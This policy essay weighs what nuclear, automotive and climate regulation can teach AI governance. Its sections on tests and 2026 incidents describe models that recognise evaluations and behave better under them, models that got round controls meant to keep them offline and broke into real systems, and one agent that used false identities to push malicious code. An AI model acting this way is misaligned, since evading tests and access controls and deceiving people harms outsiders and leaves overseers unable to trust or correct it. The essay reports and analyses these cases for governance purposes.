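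Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make a radical proposal easier to discuss, or show what won't work. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it would have preserved American dominance. One of the works concludes that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage, a lesson that doesn't depend on AI resembling a nuclear bomb.

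This seems right, but the review shows how researchers use the comparison, not whether their lessons are correct. It also left out works without recommendations, which may have excluded some people who think the comparison is useless. A difference between AI and older industries is informative only if it affects the reason an approach worked, and several differences do.

### Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe

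Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the chance that each part fails. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts. Engineers can estimate these rates by testing pumps and studying flood records, then combine thousands of such estimates.

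No comparable theory exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, so the published estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

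Duties such as ALARP are hard to apply when nobody can measure the risk, because the spending they require depends on its size. A safe-version condition is also hard to meet, because an applicant can't prove that a risk is low if nobody can measure it. But the condition at least puts the burden of that uncertainty on the applicant.

Nuclear regulators also began without such estimates. The first full probabilistic study of American reactors appeared in 1975, when the country already had more than 50. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, at least five power reactors had suffered severe melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 2,900. The study covered only two American designs, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that even good early calculations deserve limited trust.

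AI might eventually get a theory of its own, but the nuclear industry got one through decades of trial and error and lessons from accidents. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute the safety of existing reactors to this experience, along with models of how parts fail, training and oversight. They also doubt that traditional safety cases can give enough certainty about AI used inside nuclear plants. The few examples they found concerned hypothetical systems.

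### A model has no single use

A regulator can ask whether a power reactor makes electricity safely, while a general-purpose AI model may do tasks as different as writing advertisements and checking a doctor's treatment plan. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password may ask a model to summarise the employee's public profile and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and a marketing department might make both. The model has no information about how the criminal plans to use the answers, and if it refuses all such requests, it becomes useless to honest people. On this view, the main defences should therefore be elsewhere, for example in email filters or in checks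 by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

If the safety of a general-purpose model depends on how it is used, there may be no safe version of it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a safe model first or wait for one. Duties on risk creators would be less affected, because the state can also place them on the people and companies that use the model.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Evidence for this comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which found that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was an effective safeguard, although further training might undo it. The argument about context also concerns misuse,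 and is much weaker when a model does something dangerous that no user wanted.

The risk of a technology depends on how and where it is used, which was easier to assess in older industries than it is for AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had to judge the Fermi reactor at a particular site near two cities, and a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting. An AI regulator could also assess a model for specific uses and settings, but it would have to decide which of the model's many uses to examine.

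### Copies need no fuel and no site

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would need more and more control over what people may publish.

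A trained model is a file. One with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Sweden could stop the Ringhals 3 reactor from operating because it couldn't be moved, but no government could recall a model after thousands of people had downloaded it.

A prohibition can fail if even one developer breaks it, because that developer can supply everyone else. A system of duties is less vulnerable to this, but it still requires duty holders whom inspectors can find.

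People usually reply that chips and data centres are physical. Running that trillion-parameter model at a useful speed would take about eight high-end chips, and training it would take thousands. Hatz describes several proposals to control chips much as governments control uranium, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Supporters of these proposals accept that chips are harder to detect, since they aren't radioactive, and that controls on training don't stop people from using a leaked model. One supporter, Mauricio Baker, still concludes that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level they have handled in nuclear arms control, if governments prepare the methods early.

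The reply works for training and for very large operations, but not for a single stolen copy held by a criminal group, so protection against theft matters more for AI models than for reactors. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a state relying only on scarcity would be poorly protected if a breakthrough made training cheap.

### Designs change faster than certificates

The NRC certified the AP1000 reactor in 2006, and companies can still build it. AI companies replace their best models every few months. If a developer released a new model every four months and a regulator took a year to certify one, the developer would have released three newer models by the time the regulator finished.

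A safe-version condition is also harder to apply to AI because the technology changes quickly. Once KBS had shown how to dispose of spent fuel, later reactors could use the same method. But a method that makes one AI model safe may fail on a more capable successor, so developers might have to meet the condition again with each generation. General duties work better when a technology is changing, because a regulator can require a company to follow a sound procedure for every new model without knowing what the model will be like.

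Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of invention matters less than it appears to. In their view, most harm comes from using AI for important tasks, and institutions adopt new technology slowly. American factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays this slow, regulators have years to write rules for each use.

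The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that these comparisons focus on the most cautious institutions, while the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. It also argues that the most important users are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. Nothing prevents an AI company from using its latest model to develop the next one.

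The evidence since then partly supports both. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that average growth and low unemployment fitted the "normal technology" view, and American output per hour was only 2.1% higher that autumn than a year earlier. Adoption seems slow across the economy but fast at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research.

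Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 essay, noting that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their argument therefore implies that regulators have time to deal with AI in hospitals, but much less time to deal with criminals or with developers' own use of their models.

### Some models can recognise a test

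An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

Safety tests are much less useful if a model can recognise them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, and a company runs 1,000 tests. If the model can't recognise tests, the company should expect about ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, the company should expect an average of only 0.5 failures and has about a 61% chance of seeing none.

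This weakens any approach that grants permission based on test results, including safe-version conditions, staged permission and approval before sale. It has less effect on duties that continue after release, because inspectors can also examine what the system does in ordinary use.

Volkswagen wrote software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by fitting instruments to cars and driving them. An AI model can also learn in training to behave differently when tested, but without its developer intending or noticing it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately and could explain it.

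Developers can also distort results themselves by training a model to do well on a known test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, testers, customers and regulators. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests, but further from it on a few. Secrecy probably helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

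Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an ordinary engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can look inside the model and limit what it can access. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would hold against much more capable AI, just as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence agency. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes it hard to assume that AI won't surpass human ability. The engineering view may therefore be right about present systems and still be a poor basis for approving much stronger ones.

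### Tests can cause the harm

Crash tests use dummies, and drug trials use volunteers who have accepted the risk. Several AI tests in 2026 affected people and organisations that had not consented.

The first case to become public was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its past test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. They mostly took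 the real systems for part of the exercise.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued, another suspected it but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. This is some evidence that safety can depend partly on the model itself, although these were only three cases under different conditions, not a controlled experiment.

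Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, which also involved an outside tester's mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

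Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception came from the agent's persistence with a very hard task, but it couldn't tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a test.

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. They don't show how often a product on sale would do such things, because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and AISI's task was sometimes impossible to complete as the agent understood it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had already criticized many AI proposals for failing to confront the technical realities of building powerful AI safely. A rule modelled on product approval would have applied too late to prevent any of these incidents. A safe-version condition has a related problem, because developers may have to run dangerous tests to produce the required proof.

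Other fields have dangerous tests too. Physicists at EBR-I melted part of their reactor's core in an experiment, and biologists work with live germs. These fields manage the danger with remote sites, sealed laboratories and, for *E. coli*, weakened organisms. AI testers can take similar precautions. AISI decided to require a specific justification for internet access and to monitor tests as they run. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is plausible for the runs in which the model treated what it had been told as true, but less plausible for those in which it identified a target as real and carried on.

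Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but the testers hadn't taken them, even though they were among the best equipped in the world. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of internal testing grow as models improve. The duty to contain tests also has to cover outside testers and governments, because AISI, which exists to protect the public from dangerous AI, itself created a risk in July.

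### The worst accident may leave nobody to learn from it

Verma and Williams point out that many of the rules for nuclear power were written in response to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took control from them, nobody could hold an inquiry and write better rules. As with other irreversible harms, this strengthens the case for waiting and weakens the case for duties that rely on compensation or learning from past accidents.

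Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policy should start from this possibility. For accidents, they compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The harm from careless use falls mainly on the country that allowed it, so governments have a reason to be careful, and no arms race developed over power stations. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the worry. The chance of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

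They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Early warning systems, better software security and controls on dangerous biological materials would be useful whether or not AI ever threatens everyone. They are wary of restricting developers based on probabilities that reasonable people reject, and warn that if society relied on a few approved models, a flaw in any one of them would spread widely.

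The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction between speculative and other risks, arguing that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it did not exist. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. The Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who played down COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

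The asteroid example supports the AI Futures Project more than its opponents, because while the chance of impact was 2%, the sensible course was to keep watching and think about how to deflect it. But COVID-19 is an easy example to choose in hindsight, when people have forgotten the scares that came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also do propose action, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

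Much depends on whether small failures will come before large ones and whether people will respond to them. The incidents of 2026 were small, and they led OpenAI and AISI to change their practices, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones. But in several of these incidents the system gained access without anyone granting it, either through a mistake or by defeating the controls, which fits the AI Futures Project's worries better.

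The two sides could agree on most resilience measures. They disagree mainly about models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models because they spread power and help defenders, but admit that the models could make a superintelligence harder to control. The possibility of irreversible harm seems to favour caution here, since a government can repeal a licensing rule but can't recall a published model. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that concentrating power in a few companies may also be hard to reverse.

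### What climate economics adds

Climate change gives policymakers more experience with a global, possibly irreversible risk that nobody can estimate well. An article in Resources (2026), a magazine published by the research group Resources for the Future, applies an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman to AI. Weitzman argued in 2014 that warming carries a small chance of catastrophe, which can justify strong policies even if the most likely outcome is moderate.

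The argument depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 2% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 0.4% chance of losing $100 trillion. The expected losses are $0.1 trillion, $0.2 trillion and $0.4 trillion, so the least likely loss contributes the most. Economists call this pattern a fat tail. If each larger loss were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the largest would add only $0.001 trillion, and a government could almost ignore it.

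This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants a precise probability before acting. But nobody knows the shape of the tail for AI, and the argument isn't enough to decide what to do. A long delay might also have a fat tail, for example if it let a reckless government take the lead.

The *Resources* article identifies timing as the main difference between AI and climate change. The worst effects of warming are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect dangerous AI within years. That undermines the advice in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), which recommends patience, broad coalitions and gradual changes in public opinion. Climate campaigners had about half a century to make clean energy cheap, and AI campaigners have far less time if the AI Futures Project is right about how fast AI will advance.

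The 2023 essay is more useful on the other differences between AI and climate change. Scientists can measure warming objectively, but not the danger from AI. Clean power can win customers by being cheaper, whereas safe AI is unlikely to beat unsafe AI on cost. Each tenth of a degree of warming does somewhat more harm, while AI might cross an unknown threshold beyond which people can't regain control. A carbon price charges for each tonne of emissions, but AI risk has no comparable unit to charge for.

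Other differences make AI easier to deal with. Many AI developers admit the danger, which oil companies long refused to do. Slowing construction generally helps AI safety but hinders the replacement of fossil fuels. The essay also predicts that AI safety will cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That looks less certain now that OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the models it covers, and a long pause would cost far more.

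### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about people and institutions mostly carry over. Whether the product is electricity or software, companies neglect precautions that protect only outsiders, auditors try to please whoever pays them, and officials find it hard to stop a project after someone has spent billions on it. Dave and colleagues draw on aviation and clinical trials to recommend compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, which regulators can require without calculating the chance of a catastrophe. Incident reports may be even more valuable for AI than for aircraft, because small failures could be the only ones anyone can learn from.

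Testing dangerous things in isolation is also possible with AI, though the isolation of a sealed network is harder to check than that of a remote site in Idaho.

Lessons that rely on a well-understood physical hazard transfer much less well to AI. Regulators can't yet calculate with any confidence whether catastrophic AI risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and they can't treat a few years without a catastrophe as proof of safety. They can still use a numerical limit to state how much risk society will accept, but developers have no reliable way to show that they have met it. Certifying a design once and building it for decades makes little sense for a product that changes every few months.

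A safe-version condition could still work if it covered only a particular ability or use and required fresh evidence for each new generation of models. That would be a much heavier burden than Sweden placed on its reactor owners, who needed to find only one acceptable way to bury their waste.
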